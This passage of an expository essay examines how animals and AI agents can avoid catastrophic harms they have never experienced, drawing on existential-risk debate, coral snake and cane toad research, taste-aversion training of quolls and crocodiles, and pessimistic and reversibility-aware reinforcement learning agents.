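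The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that humanity faces some dangers of this second kind. He classifies risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims could recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that it could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

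Bostrom concludes that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because there would be no chance to learn from the error. People would have to foresee such threats and pay to prevent them before any had occurred. He also doubts that people's instincts would help much. Humanity has learned to deal with poisonous foods, epidemics, earthquakes and wars through repeated experience, but nobody has lived through an existential catastrophe, so people may not take the possibility seriously enough.

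The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was the best-known defender of trial and error. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter written days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he objected to the idea that society should allow nothing new until it has proof that no harm will follow. He thought the steam engine would never have survived that standard. Early models of a machine are rarely reliable, and engineers make later ones safer by correcting what went wrong. With fewer trials, more errors go uncorrected, including errors in technologies people already use.

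He also argued that possible harms are endless compared with those that have happened, so a society that tried to prevent them all would use up the resources it needed to cope with the ones it missed. He preferred what he called resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. In energy policy, this meant using many different sources so that a failure in one would not be ruinous. According to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of his ideas, he thought that free societies learn about dangers because large numbers of people make small ventures into the unknown, some of which end badly.

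Wildavsky's case is strong where the ventures are small and separate, as with the 1,000 plants. It gives no reason to run a trial that could destroy everyone, and he did not claim that it did. His letter allows for guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Sanford Weiner (1978) considered a society that sees itself as so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. The publisher's summary of Wildavsky's later book *Searching for Safety* describes a similar position, that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, although resilience is usually better.

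Wildavsky and Bostrom therefore agree more than their slogans suggest. They still differ on how many dangers belong in the exceptional category and how well anyone can identify them. "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left," Wildavsky wrote, and he doubted that theory could replace experience cheaply. Bostrom's own list gives that doubt some support, since it runs from nuclear war to the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone might shut down, and preventing everything on it could be very expensive.

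Bostrom would reply that a danger can be worth acting on even if it later turns out to have been imaginary. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because the people deciding could not be sure. They could not have found out by experiment without taking the risk they were worried about. Wildavsky's argument about cost is a good reason to be selective about which theoretical dangers to guard against, but a test like that would still not have been a safe way to learn.

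Morone and Woodhouse describe a case in which scientists started cautiously and relaxed as they learned more. In the mid-1970s, many people feared that splicing genes from one organism into another would create new epidemic diseases. Researchers worked under rules and safeguards, and after thousands of experiments without any known harm to health, most of the fear had gone. But three thousand safe experiments would rule out only risks above about one in a thousand per experiment, and a risk of that size is far too high for something that might start a pandemic. Anyone justified in feeling reassured must also have relied on the safeguards and on what biologists knew about the organisms.

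## Inherited caution and survivable first lessons

Coral snakes live in the warmer parts of the Americas, and most have bright rings of red, yellow and black. Their venom can kill a small bird or mammal within minutes. Some harmless and mildly venomous snakes have similar rings. Biologists usually explain such a resemblance as Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species benefits from looking like a dangerous one that predators have learned to avoid. But a bird killed by the first coral snake it attacks can't learn to avoid them, so it is hard to see how the rings could protect the coral snakes, let alone their mimics.

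### The coral snake problem

The German biologist Wolfgang Wickler proposed that the deadly snakes are mimics too. A bird bitten by a mildly venomous snake would feel ill, recover and avoid ringed snakes afterwards. Both the deadly species and the harmless ones would then benefit from looking like the mild one. Wickler called this Mertensian mimicry, after the herpetologist Robert Mertens. The explanation still assumes that predators learn, but it works only if they usually meet the mild species first.

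Wickler also wrote that there was no evidence of any predator recognising a coral snake innately. Smith (1975) provided some in *Innate Recognition of Coral Snake Pattern by a Possible Avian Predator*. She studied turquoise-browed motmots, Central American birds that eat lizards and probably small snakes. She took nine chicks, aged 6 to 20 days, from four broods and reared them by hand until they could catch their own prey. Motmots nest in burrows, so the chicks had never had a chance to see a ringed snake.

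Smith put a painted wooden cylinder, about 8 cm long and 1 cm thick, on the floor of each brood's cage and counted the birds' pecks for five minutes. Some cylinders had the pattern all over and others only on one end.

| Pattern | Pecks at the fully painted model | Share of pecks at the painted end of the other model | Share at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow with red rings | 0 | 15% | 80% |
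| Yellow with red stripes | 60 | 47% | 38% |
| Green with blue rings | 89 | 67% | 33% |

When the birds first saw the model with red and yellow rings all over, they flew to the opposite corner of the cage, and many gave alarm calls. They were reacting to the combination of colours and rings, because they didn't avoid the striped model, which had the same colours in the same proportions, and they readily attacked green and blue rings.

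Nine birds is a small sample, and broodmates shared a cage, so one bird's alarm may have frightened the others. But all four broods were frightened by the one pattern that resembled a deadly local animal, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The chicks came from a part of Costa Rica with two venomous ringed snakes, either of which could probably kill a motmot. Apparently no milder species lived there for the birds to learn from, so Wickler's mechanism could not have worked. Smith suggested that the mechanism might not be necessary elsewhere either, since a mimic is just as safe whether predators inherit their avoidance or learn it. She also cited reports of other birds catching coral snakes, so the aversion is not universal.

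This caution may not be universal even among predators of the same species. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) describes a study by David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig, in which harmless kingsnakes benefited from looking like coral snakes only where coral snakes live. This pattern makes sense whether the local predators learn their caution or inherit it, because a predator that refuses ringed snakes where there are no coral snakes misses meals and gains nothing.

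### Caution that no individual learned

Natural selection can make a population cautious without any of its members learning from a harm. Suppose that 1% of the birds in a population are born wary of ringed snakes, and that in each generation the snakes kill 10% of the others before they breed. If chicks always take after their parents, the ratio of wary to unwary birds grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per generation. Wary birds will make up half the population after about 44 generations and 99% after about 87.

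This process needs a few wary birds to start with, and a hazard that kills only part of the population at a time. It is slow, and many birds die along the way. But it can make a population wary of a hazard that always kills on the first encounter, which individual learning cannot do, however fast it is.

The American psychologist Robert Bolles thought that most defences against predators must come from natural selection. In *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970), he argued against the idea that wild animals learn to escape predators as laboratory rats learn to avoid shocks. The rat repeatedly gets a warning signal followed by a shock. An owl gives no such signal before it pounces, and a mouse does not survive enough attacks to learn this way. Bolles concluded that the mouse must be born with defences that work, such as fleeing and freezing, and that it uses them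 against almost anything sudden or strange.

This also explained why laboratory rats quickly learn to avoid a shock by running away, but many have great trouble learning to avoid it by pressing a lever, which frightened rats don't naturally do. According to Bouton and Fanselow's obituary, *Robert C. Bolles (1928-1994)* (1996), Bolles's work on fear led him to think that animals need to learn more about their environments than about their own behaviour. For example, a mouse that freezes by instinct may still have to learn where owls hunt.

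Caution about steep drops may also be inherited. In 1960 the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a chequered pattern directly beneath one half and far below the other, so that one side looked like a drop but was safe to cross. Chicks less than a day old avoided the deep side, and so did very young lambs and goats. Of the 27 human babies who crawled off the central board, all crossed the shallow side at least once and only three went onto the deep side.

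The chicks are good evidence of inherited caution because they had had little time to learn from falls. The babies were 6 to 14 months old and might have learned to be cautious. Joseph Campos and his colleagues later found that younger babies' hearts slowed over the deep side, a sign of interest rather than fear, and that babies with more crawling experience were more likely to avoid it. In experiments by Karen Adolph, babies who judged gaps well while sitting misjudged similar gaps while crawling, and an experimenter had to catch them. Babies therefore seem to learn much of their caution about edges. They can usually do so without serious injury because their early falls are short and an adult is often nearby.

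### When a fixed response is better than learning

Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens argued in 2009 that environmental change favours learning when it alters which action is best from one generation to the next, but favours a fixed response when it makes an individual's experience a less reliable guide to what it should do later. Biologists had previously said simply that change favours learning. In the simplest case, a fixed response is right as often as the usual best action is best, and a learner is right as often as its experience is reliable. If experience is right 80% of the time, a fixed response does better than learning when one action is best 95% of the time, but worse when that action is best only 55% of the time.

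They tested the theory on fruit flies over 30 generations. The flies chose between two places to lay their eggs, and bitter quinine gave them information about which was better. The researchers varied how reliable this information was and how consistently one place was better. Learning evolved under some combinations and selection acted against it under others, as the theory predicted. In a later experiment published in 2014, flies became better at learning about whichever cue, colour or smell, had reliably predicted quinine for their ancestors, so selection can also produce preparedness.

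Counting correct choices leaves out how bad a mistake is. Suppose that a bird will meet ten ringed snakes in its life. In some regions these snakes are harmless, and eating one raises the bird's expected number of offspring by 0.1%. In other regions, the first one it attacks will kill it. A bird that tries the first snake and learns from the result gains 1% in a harmless region and loses everything in a deadly one. A bird that always avoids them gains and loses nothing. If s is the chance that a bird lives in a deadly region, inborn avoidance is better when

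s × 1 > (1 − s) × 0.01

which is true whenever s is above about 1%. If the snake's bite were only a nuisance that reduced the bird's expected number of offspring by 0.1%, inborn avoidance would be better only when s was above 91%.

The more severe the first harm, the less reliable a cue has to be for natural selection to favour a fixed response to it. But the cue has to persist for many generations, because selection acts slowly.

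### Hazards that no ancestor met

Inherited caution is therefore little use against a new hazard unless the hazard resembles an old one. For example, people introduced cane toads to Queensland in 1935 to control pests. The toads are highly toxic, with toxins very different from those of native Australian frogs. They have since spread across the north of the country, where many predators attack them and die.

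One victim is the northern quoll, a cat-sized carnivorous marsupial. In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) report that quoll populations crashed shortly after toads reached Kakadu National Park, and that several died out. In the Artesian Range, the Australian Wildlife Conservancy recorded a 73% decline across eight sites after the toads arrived.

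Some predators are cautious about prey they have never encountered. In *Choose your meals carefully*, a study of monitor lizards, about 40% of the lizards from toad-free areas refused a toad's leg but readily ate other food. Where toads had invaded, the lizards' willingness to eat them soon disappeared and was still minimal 80 years later. The lizards that ate toads may have died, the others may have learned to avoid them, or both.

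These explanations are difficult to separate in wild animals. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* reports that rainbowfish from waters with cane toads attacked toad tadpoles less than other rainbowfish did, even before they had touched one in the experiment. These fish had lived in captivity for months, but they could have remembered tadpoles from before their capture. They were also less inclined to attack harmless native tadpoles, so their caution made them miss safe food.

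A population can also lose its caution when the danger disappears. In 2003, the Northern Territory government moved 45 quolls to Astell Island, which had no toads, according to Science News Explores' *Uh oh! New approach to saving this species imperiled it*. The island also had no large predators. Island Conservation reports that after 13 generations the island quolls no longer avoided the scent of predators such as dingoes and feral cats, although mainland quolls still did. When researchers moved some island quolls to the mainland, dingoes and cats killed many of them.

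### Small first doses

Neophobia, a reluctance to eat or approach unfamiliar things, can keep an animal's first dose of a poison small enough to survive, as it was for Elton's rodents. Rats rarely eat a lethal dose of a new bait, according to *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse*, a review of research on taste aversion.

Suppose that 2 grams of a bait makes a rat ill and 10 grams kills it. A rat that eats 12 grams at its first meal will die, however fast it learns. A rat that eats 3 grams and waits will feel ill and can then learn to avoid the bait. Neophobia therefore protects the rat by limiting its first dose, and the learning that follows makes the protection last.

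This caution fails if the smallest dose that causes illness is close to the lethal dose, or if the illness comes too late. Modern rat poisons often take days to cause symptoms, so a rat can keep returning to the bait until it has eaten a lethal dose. The rat also has to be cautious again each time the poison comes in a different food. Rzóska found that rats that had learned to avoid a poisoned bait readily ate the same poison in a different bait.

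Neophobia may also explain why more male quolls than females die from eating toads. O'Donnell and her co-authors write that males attack large, unfamiliar frogs without sniffing them first and are more likely to bite the toad's poison glands. A more cautious female may survive the same toad and learn to avoid toads.

### Teaching quolls about toads

Conservationists have tried to teach predators to avoid toads before they meet a dangerous one. O'Donnell and colleagues trained 31 young captive-bred quolls by feeding each one a dead toad that weighed less than 2 grams, too small to kill it, and contained added thiabendazole, a drug that causes nausea. They then fitted these quolls and 31 untrained ones with radio collars and released them at five sites with toads.

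Within hours, the researchers saw four untrained quolls attack large toads, convulse and die. Toads killed at least five of the 17 untrained males and two of the trained ones. The researchers did not confirm any deaths from toads among the females.

They also estimated the chance that a quoll would survive from one day to the next. This was 0.88 with training and 0.58 without for males, and 0.94 and 0.84 for females. Over ten days, these rates imply survival of 28% with training and less than 1% without for males, and 54% and 17% for females. These figures underestimate true survival because the method could not fully distinguish quolls that had died from those that had left the area. They also cover all causes of death. The difference between trained and untrained quolls is still large.

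The two trained males that died may not have become ill enough during training, or may not have recognised a large, moving toad as the same animal as the tiny dead one. Training has to be mild enough for the animal to survive, but similar enough to the lethal hazard that the animal applies what it learned.

A later release in Kakadu gave a similar result at first. *Out of the frying pan* (Jolly 2018) reports that toads killed almost all of the seven untrained quolls within three days, while the 22 trained quolls survived longer and some mated. But dingoes killed many of the trained quolls. Kakadu National Park's *Expansion of the 'Toad Smart' Quolls Project* reports that only three trained quolls were still alive at the site after three weeks. The park released nine more trained quolls in 2017, and toads are believed to have killed five of them. The park then stopped the releases until the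 method could be improved.

Training captive quolls one at a time would not save the wild populations, so researchers developed baits that wild quolls could find. Indigo, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Not such silly sausages*, found evidence that quolls avoided toads after eating sausages made from toad meat. Indigo (2023), in *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level*, describes the next step, a field trial in the Kimberley region of Western Australia. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers put out baits for three quoll populations but not for four others, and used camera traps to estimate quoll numbers before and after toads arrived.

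The populations without baits fell by 65%, and those with baits fell by 94%. Most trained animals lost their aversion within 120 days, which could explain why the baits did not help, but not why the baited populations did worse. The researchers had not assigned the sites at random, so the baited populations may have been more vulnerable from the start. The dose of thiabendazole may also have been too low. If so, some quolls would have eaten toad meat without getting ill, which would have made a later aversion harder to learn. Indigo concludes that the cause cannot be determined from the trial, and suggests that some earlier signs of lasting training may have been signs of inherited aversion.

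### Small toads for lizards, baits for crocodiles

Training with live toads has worked better for monitor lizards. Young toads are much less toxic than adults, and a monitor that eats one usually gets ill and recovers. Country Needs People's *Indigenous rangers and scientists teach reptiles to avoid toads* describes an 18-month study in which rangers and scientists trained wild yellow-spotted monitors with small toads. Nine of the 16 trained lizards survived more than 110 days, compared with one of 31 untrained lizards. The longest known survival of a trained lizard was 482 days.

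The first toads to invade an area are large adults, so wild monitors meet toads that can kill them before they meet any small enough to survive eating. Researchers have tried to reverse the order by releasing eggs, tadpoles and young toads just before the adults arrive, as Scientific American explains. In *Teacher toads* (2024), Ward-Fear, Bunuba Rangers and colleagues tested this across a remote landscape, and the crocodile researchers below describe it as a success.

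Freshwater crocodiles are too large and dangerous to train by hand. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, hung 2,395 baits above the water in four gorge systems in the Kimberley. Each bait was a toad carcass with the head, poison glands and internal organs removed and lithium chloride added to the legs. On the first and last of five nights, the researchers also hung up chicken necks to check whether the crocodiles were simply full.

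The crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first night and 51% on the fifth. At one isolated group of pools, they took nearly all of the chicken and toad baits on the first night, but 76% of the chicken and only 26% of the toad on the last. They had therefore become wary of the toad baits in particular. The researchers didn't offer untreated toad meat, so the crocodiles might have learned to avoid the salty drug in the baits instead of the toad itself.

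The best evidence that the crocodiles avoided live toads comes from crocodile deaths. At Danggu Geikie Gorge, where rangers run boat tours daily in the dry season, nobody saw a dead crocodile from 2011 to 2017. Toads arrived in 2019, and in late 2021 the researchers put out baits there but not at Roundwater, a nearby stretch of water.

| Year | Dead crocodiles at Danggu (share of population) | Dead crocodiles at Roundwater (share of population) |
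|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | No figure |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, of which 3 after the baiting (1.5%) | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues calculate that deaths at Danggu fell by 95% after the baiting, but this probably overstates the effect of the baits. Only nine crocodiles had died there in 2021 by the time the baiting ended, far fewer than in all of 2020, so deaths may already have been falling. The crocodiles most willing to eat toads may have died in the first two years. Also, the only site without baits had just 20 to 30 crocodiles or so. Even so, the death rate at Roundwater stayed high for two years while the rate at Danggu was much lower.

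Deaths at Danggu rose again in 2022, when the researchers did not repeat the baiting. At another gorge, where they baited again, the crocodiles took many baits at first but lost interest faster than in the previous year. Some had presumably lost their aversion and learned it again. Ward-Fear and her co-authors recommend that managers keep baiting for several years. Once the toads start breeding in an area, small ones will be plentiful, and predators may be able to get their first lesson from those.

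## Foreseeing a harm that has never been suffered

A quoll has to get sick from a toad once before it learns to avoid them. A decorator carrying a metal ladder may stop before she raises it under a power line, although she has never had a shock from one and has no inborn fear of ladders. She knows that the line carries current, that metal conducts it and that the ladder is long enough to reach the line, so she can predict the result of an action she has never tried.

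To do this she needs a world model, an internal representation that predicts what an action would lead to. Psychologists and computer scientists call a choice model-based if it relies on such predictions, and model-free if it relies on stored values that the learner has built up from past results.

### Valuing an action before trying it

The usual formula for the value of an action is

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a)[R + γV(s′)]

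Here s is the present situation, a is the action and s′ is a situation that might follow. P(s′|s,a) is the model's probability that s′ follows if the agent takes action a in s. R is the immediate reward or penalty, and V(s′) is the value of s′ if the agent acts well from then on. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Σ sums over every situation that might follow, so Q is an average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

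The cliff-walking program, for example, loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. The cliff runs along one edge, between the start and the goal. Suppose a wind gives every step along the row beside the cliff a 10% chance of ending in a fall and a return to the start. The program has an accurate model, uses γ = 1 and is just above the start.

If it steps along the edge and stays up, the best route from the next square costs 13 more points. If it falls, the best route from the start costs 15. The value of the step is therefore

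0.9 × (−1 − 13) + 0.1 × (−100 − 15) = −24.1

Moving up a row, out of the wind, loses 1 point, and the remaining route loses another 13, so the move has a value of −14. The program moves up without first having to fall.

A model-free program would keep one number for this step and lower it only after a fall. The program with a model can foresee the fall by combining things it learned separately, such as the strength of the wind on safe squares and the position of the cliff on a map.

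The drawback is the amount of calculation, because each V(s′) depends on the actions available in s′, whose values depend on the situations after that. With four possible moves per square, there are about 67 million ways to take 13 steps. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that this gives a brain good reason to have both methods, since a model makes better use of limited experience but stored values are available immediately. They also mention a proposal that expecting punishment makes people stop exploring a branch of possibilities early. Someone who does this may miss a good outcome beyond a bad step.

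### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats could change how they valued a cue without experiencing its outcome again. They trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid into the cage, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, the rats received a squirt in the mouth of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. After a second they received sugar solution, and nothing followed the third. The rats soon turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

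After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day the levers reappeared without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever on its first appearance and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

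The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot explain this. Every earlier squirt of salt had disgusted the rats, so the lever's stored value should have stayed negative until they tasted salt in their new state. They liked the salt when they tasted it later that day, but this did not make the lever any more attractive. Once their sodium levels recovered, the rats partly went back to avoiding the lever without having tasted the strong solution again.

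Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula that adds log κ to the cue's learned value, where κ represents the state of the body and brain. When κ is 1, log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −2 and the deficiency raises log κ to 5, the cue's value becomes +3. But raising every cue's value by the same amount would have made the sugar lever more attractive too. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the salt lever must have reminded the rats of the taste of salt, not only that something bad was coming. The rats' brains could then value that taste according to the body's need for sodium.

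This is good evidence that an animal can recompute a value, but the rats went from avoidance to attraction, and caution requires the opposite change. The rats also knew the taste well, and their inherited appetite for salt supplied its new value. In some earlier experiments, rats in the same state did not repeat actions that had once brought them salt until they had tasted it again. Robinson and Berridge suggest that their own rats behaved differently because they had a distinctive cue. A rat may therefore be able to revalue a lever in front of it without being able to use the new value in a plan.

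### An aversion to a food that was absent

Animals can also come to value a food less without eating it. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that the psychologist Peter Holland published in 1981. Rats first learned that a tone came before sucrose. Holland then played the tone without sucrose and made the rats ill with lithium chloride. The rats later consumed less sucrose, although it had never made them ill.

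In one version of the experiment, two sounds came before two differently flavoured foods, and the rats avoided only the flavour whose sound had preceded the illness, so general wariness after an illness does not explain the result. The sound seems to have evoked the taste of the absent food, which the rats then associated with illness. Holland (2008), in *A comparison of two methods of assessing representation-mediated food aversions*, recalls that shock did not have this effect when he measured how much the rats ate. The imagined taste, like the real one in Garcia and Koelling's experiment, was easier to associate with illness than with shock.

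In normal mice, the effect occurs only early in training. Kim and Koh (2016), in *Impaired Reality Testing in Mice Lacking Phospholipase Cβ1*, trained mice to expect sugar pellets after an odour, then paired the odour alone with illness. Normal mice became averse to the sugar after three days of training but not after four. Mutant mice used as a model of schizophrenia still developed the aversion after four days. One explanation is that the odour at first evokes something so much like the taste of sugar that mice cannot tell the two apart, and that normal mice soon learn to distinguish them.

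If that is right, the aversion comes from a kind of confusion rather than planning. It is also mistaken, since the sugar was harmless, and the animals still had to be ill to acquire it. But the two lines of research show that rodents can call up an absent outcome and change its value without experiencing it again, whether or not they have to feel anything in the process. An animal would need both abilities to foresee a harm.

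### What safe experience leaves open

Foreseeing a harm depends on the model being right about the action in question. Suppose an engineer hangs weights of up to 50 kilograms from a rope and finds that it stretches 1 millimetre per kilogram. A straight line fits all her measurements and predicts that a 200-kilogram load will stretch the rope by 200 millimetres, but the rope snaps at 120 kilograms. Her measurements were correct but contained no information about snapping.

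More tests at 50 kilograms would not help. If she thinks the rope is 99% likely to hold a heavy load and 1% likely to snap, and both hypotheses predict the same results for light loads, a thousand more light loads will not change those probabilities. The agent in Heaven or Hell has the same problem before its first move.

What an agent should do with such a belief depends on how bad the harm would be. Suppose it is 99% sure that an untried action is safe and gains 1, and 1% sure that the action is fatal. If death counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected value is

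0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

and the agent refuses. If death counts as a loss of only 50, the expected value is 0.99 − 0.50, or +0.49, and the agent acts. It changes its mind at a loss of 99. The same model can therefore produce a cautious agent or a reckless one, depending on a number that the designer has to choose. With the loss set at 50, an agent that met 100 separate risks like this would take them all, and its chance of surviving would be about 37%.

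If the agent never considered the hypothesis that acting is fatal, that hypothesis has probability zero and adds nothing to the expected loss. The expected value of acting is then 1, so the agent always acts, even if the designer set the loss from death at a billion. Safe experience won't correct this, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, which can't raise it above zero.

Planning can make a model's errors more dangerous, because the planner looks for the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose 100 untried actions are all worth nothing, but the model's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner will choose the action that the model overestimates most, which will seem to be worth about 2.5 on average.

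An agent's learned model may also become accurate about a danger only after the agent has encountered it. The planning agent that Shaik and Venkataraman tested could learn to get past the trap only because the experiment continued after the agent had fallen in.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

One response is to act as if the world were one of the worst that seem plausible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite a 2003 finding that an early version of this idea, always planning for the worst possible result, hurt agents' performance more than it helped. Later methods allowed for a limited error in the model's probabilities. But an agent can't know that its errors are small everywhere without exploring, which includes visiting the failures it is supposed to avoid.

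Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a large set of possible worlds and a probability for each. At every step it does the following:

1. It ranks the worlds from most to least probable.
2. It keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief.
3. For each plan, it finds the lowest value that the plan would have in any of the worlds it kept.
4. It chooses the plan whose lowest value is highest.

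With β at 0.95, the agent that was 99% sure an action was safe ignores the fatal world and acts, however large the loss, because the safe world alone covers enough of its belief. With β at 0.995, it has to keep both worlds, and it refuses even if death counts as a loss of only 50. Caution in this method depends on whether the fatal world is plausible enough to keep, so the designer has to choose β instead of the exact size of a catastrophic loss.

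The agent also has a mentor, who can choose an action for it. The agent defers to the mentor if every plan's worst case is zero, the lowest possible reward. It is also more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to do much better than the agent's own cautious plan.

To prove that the agent is safe, Cohen and Hutter imagine a twin of the real world. The two are identical until some event, such as a chemical leak, happens for the first time, after which the twin gives zero reward forever. Before the first leak, no observation can distinguish the twin from the real world, so the twin never loses probability relative to the real world. If β is high enough, the agent therefore always keeps the twin in its set. Any plan that would cause a leak then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or defers to the mentor.

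This turns the engineer's problem into a source of safety. Safe experience could not tell her whether the rope would snap, and for the same reason it cannot persuade the pessimistic agent that the first leak would be harmless. If w is the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start, the chance that the agent never causes the first leak by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a guaranteed chance of zero when β is 0.999 and 99% when β is 0.99999. The designers don't have to describe the leak or even think of it, but the agent's set of worlds must include the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world that a computer could simulate within certain limits of time and memory.

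An agent that considered every conceivable disaster could end up never acting without its mentor. But each time the mentor does something new and no disaster follows, the agent can rule out the worlds in which that action was disastrous. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero.

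The agent does more than copy the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time.

An agent with this guarantee avoids good unprecedented events as well as bad ones, so it might refuse to be the first to try a new treatment that would have worked. The guarantee also requires the real world to be among the possible worlds the agent considers, and that set has to be so large that no practical computer could do the calculations. Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an ideal that practical methods might approximate. The results about its performance hold only eventually, with no limit on how long that takes.

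### Learning which steps cannot be undone

In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a more practical method, which uses the order of events to learn whether an action is reversible. As Plaut and colleagues explain it, if one situation always comes before another, the agent can infer that it cannot return from the second to the first.

In recordings of a kitchen, an open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it, but a whole cup always comes before a broken one. A program can learn to guess which of two moments in a recording came first. If it does no better than chance, the change between them is probably reversible, but if it is nearly always right, the change probably goes only one way, and an agent can avoid actions that would cause it. Nobody has to label the broken cup as bad, because the program learns from the order of moments in the recording.

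The program still needs recordings in which something breaks, but the agent using it need not have caused the damage. The recordings might come from another kitchen, or show cups that nobody minded losing. If nothing in them resembles the harm, the program has no basis for recognising it. The order of events can also be misleading. If every recording starts with a robot at its charging station, the station always comes first, even though the robot could return to it at any time.

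Some irreversible changes are harmless, such as cooking an egg, and some harms are reversible, such as a nettle sting. An agent that avoids everything irreversible will therefore be cautious about some harmless actions, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent is. Plaut and colleagues also point out that the 2021 method has no formal bound on how much worse the agent might do than the best policy.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) builds on the idea by using a learned classifier to check whether the agent's current state is irreversible. The classifier can identify an agent that is already stuck, but by then it is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

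*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the original method for comparing only moments within a fixed period, which can make a change that takes a long time to reverse look permanent. The original also uses a single threshold to decide which actions to block, and researchers have to adjust it for each new environment. In place of the classifier, *Learning to Undo* uses the agent's own experience to keep a running estimate of whether the agent can return to an earlier state within a chosen number of steps. It lowers the estimated value of some actions that seem hard to reverse, and adds a rollback that returns the agent to an earlier state after a misstep.

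A surgical robot cannot undo a fatal cut. Its record of successful returns also contains nothing about a cut it has never made, so it would need to learn about that cut from a simulator, other robots' records or a surgeon.

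## Learning from others by observation, instruction and asking for help

Someone who sees a companion die after eating a mushroom can avoid that kind without tasting it, and can warn people who didn't see the death. Similarly, a surgeon who has heard of other surgeons making a fatal cut can warn a robot about it, even if neither she nor the robot has ever made it.

Even partial knowledge helps a great deal. The animal that faced 20 hazards, each with a 10% chance of killing it at first contact, had about a 12% chance of surviving them all. If it could learn from others to avoid 15 of them, it would have only five first contacts to survive, and its chance of survival would rise to 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

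### Monkeys that learned from videos

Wild-reared rhesus monkeys fear snakes, but most laboratory-reared ones show no fear at first. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka and her colleagues found that laboratory monkeys quickly became very afraid of snakes if they spent several sessions watching a wild-reared monkey panic at one.

To test whether monkeys can learn any fear by watching another monkey, researchers must show them a monkey panicking at something harmless. The monkey must also seem equally frightened of the snake and the harmless object, because observers become more afraid when the other monkey is more frightened. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, did this by editing videotape. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then replaced the snake in the picture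 with either a smaller toy snake or silk flowers.

The observers were 22 laboratory-reared monkeys with no experience of snakes or flowers. Each watched two tapes per session for 12 sessions. On every tape, the filmed monkey appeared to panic six times, for a minute at a time, at either snakes or flowers. In between, it calmly reached over wooden blocks to get food.

Before and after this training, the experimenters put food behind an open box, so the observer had to reach over whatever was inside. They timed each reach and counted signs of fear, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. After the training, the monkeys that had watched the snake tapes took longer to reach over a toy snake than over a block and showed more signs of fear. Those that had watched the flower tapes reached over flowers as readily as before.

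In a companion study, monkeys learned about as quickly when flowers signalled food as when toy snakes did, which suggests that flowers aren't simply hard for monkeys to learn about. This comes close to the crossed experiment missing from the research on people, and it favours preparedness over the idea that snakes just matter more. The match is imperfect because the food test used a different procedure.

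A second experiment tested whether the sight of panic might also have made the monkeys wary of anything like a snake, whatever the panic had been about. Twenty other monkeys saw both a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit on tape, one with panic and the other without. Those that saw panic at the crocodile came to fear it but not the rabbit, while those that saw panic at the rabbit came to fear neither.

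One of the two filmed monkeys had grown up in the laboratory and had herself learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey, so half of the tapes each observer watched showed a fear learned by observation.

This kind of learning can also be fast. In another study, Mineka and Cook found that monkeys acquired a significant fear of snakes after one session of watching another monkey show fear of them. The other monkey's fear distressed all the observers at first, but those that could not see the snake stopped reacting in later sessions.

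The monkeys' failure to learn a fear of flowers shows the limit of this kind of protection. If a new danger looked more like a flower than a snake, they might not learn to fear it even after watching others panic at it for weeks.

### Fear from a film and fear from a sentence

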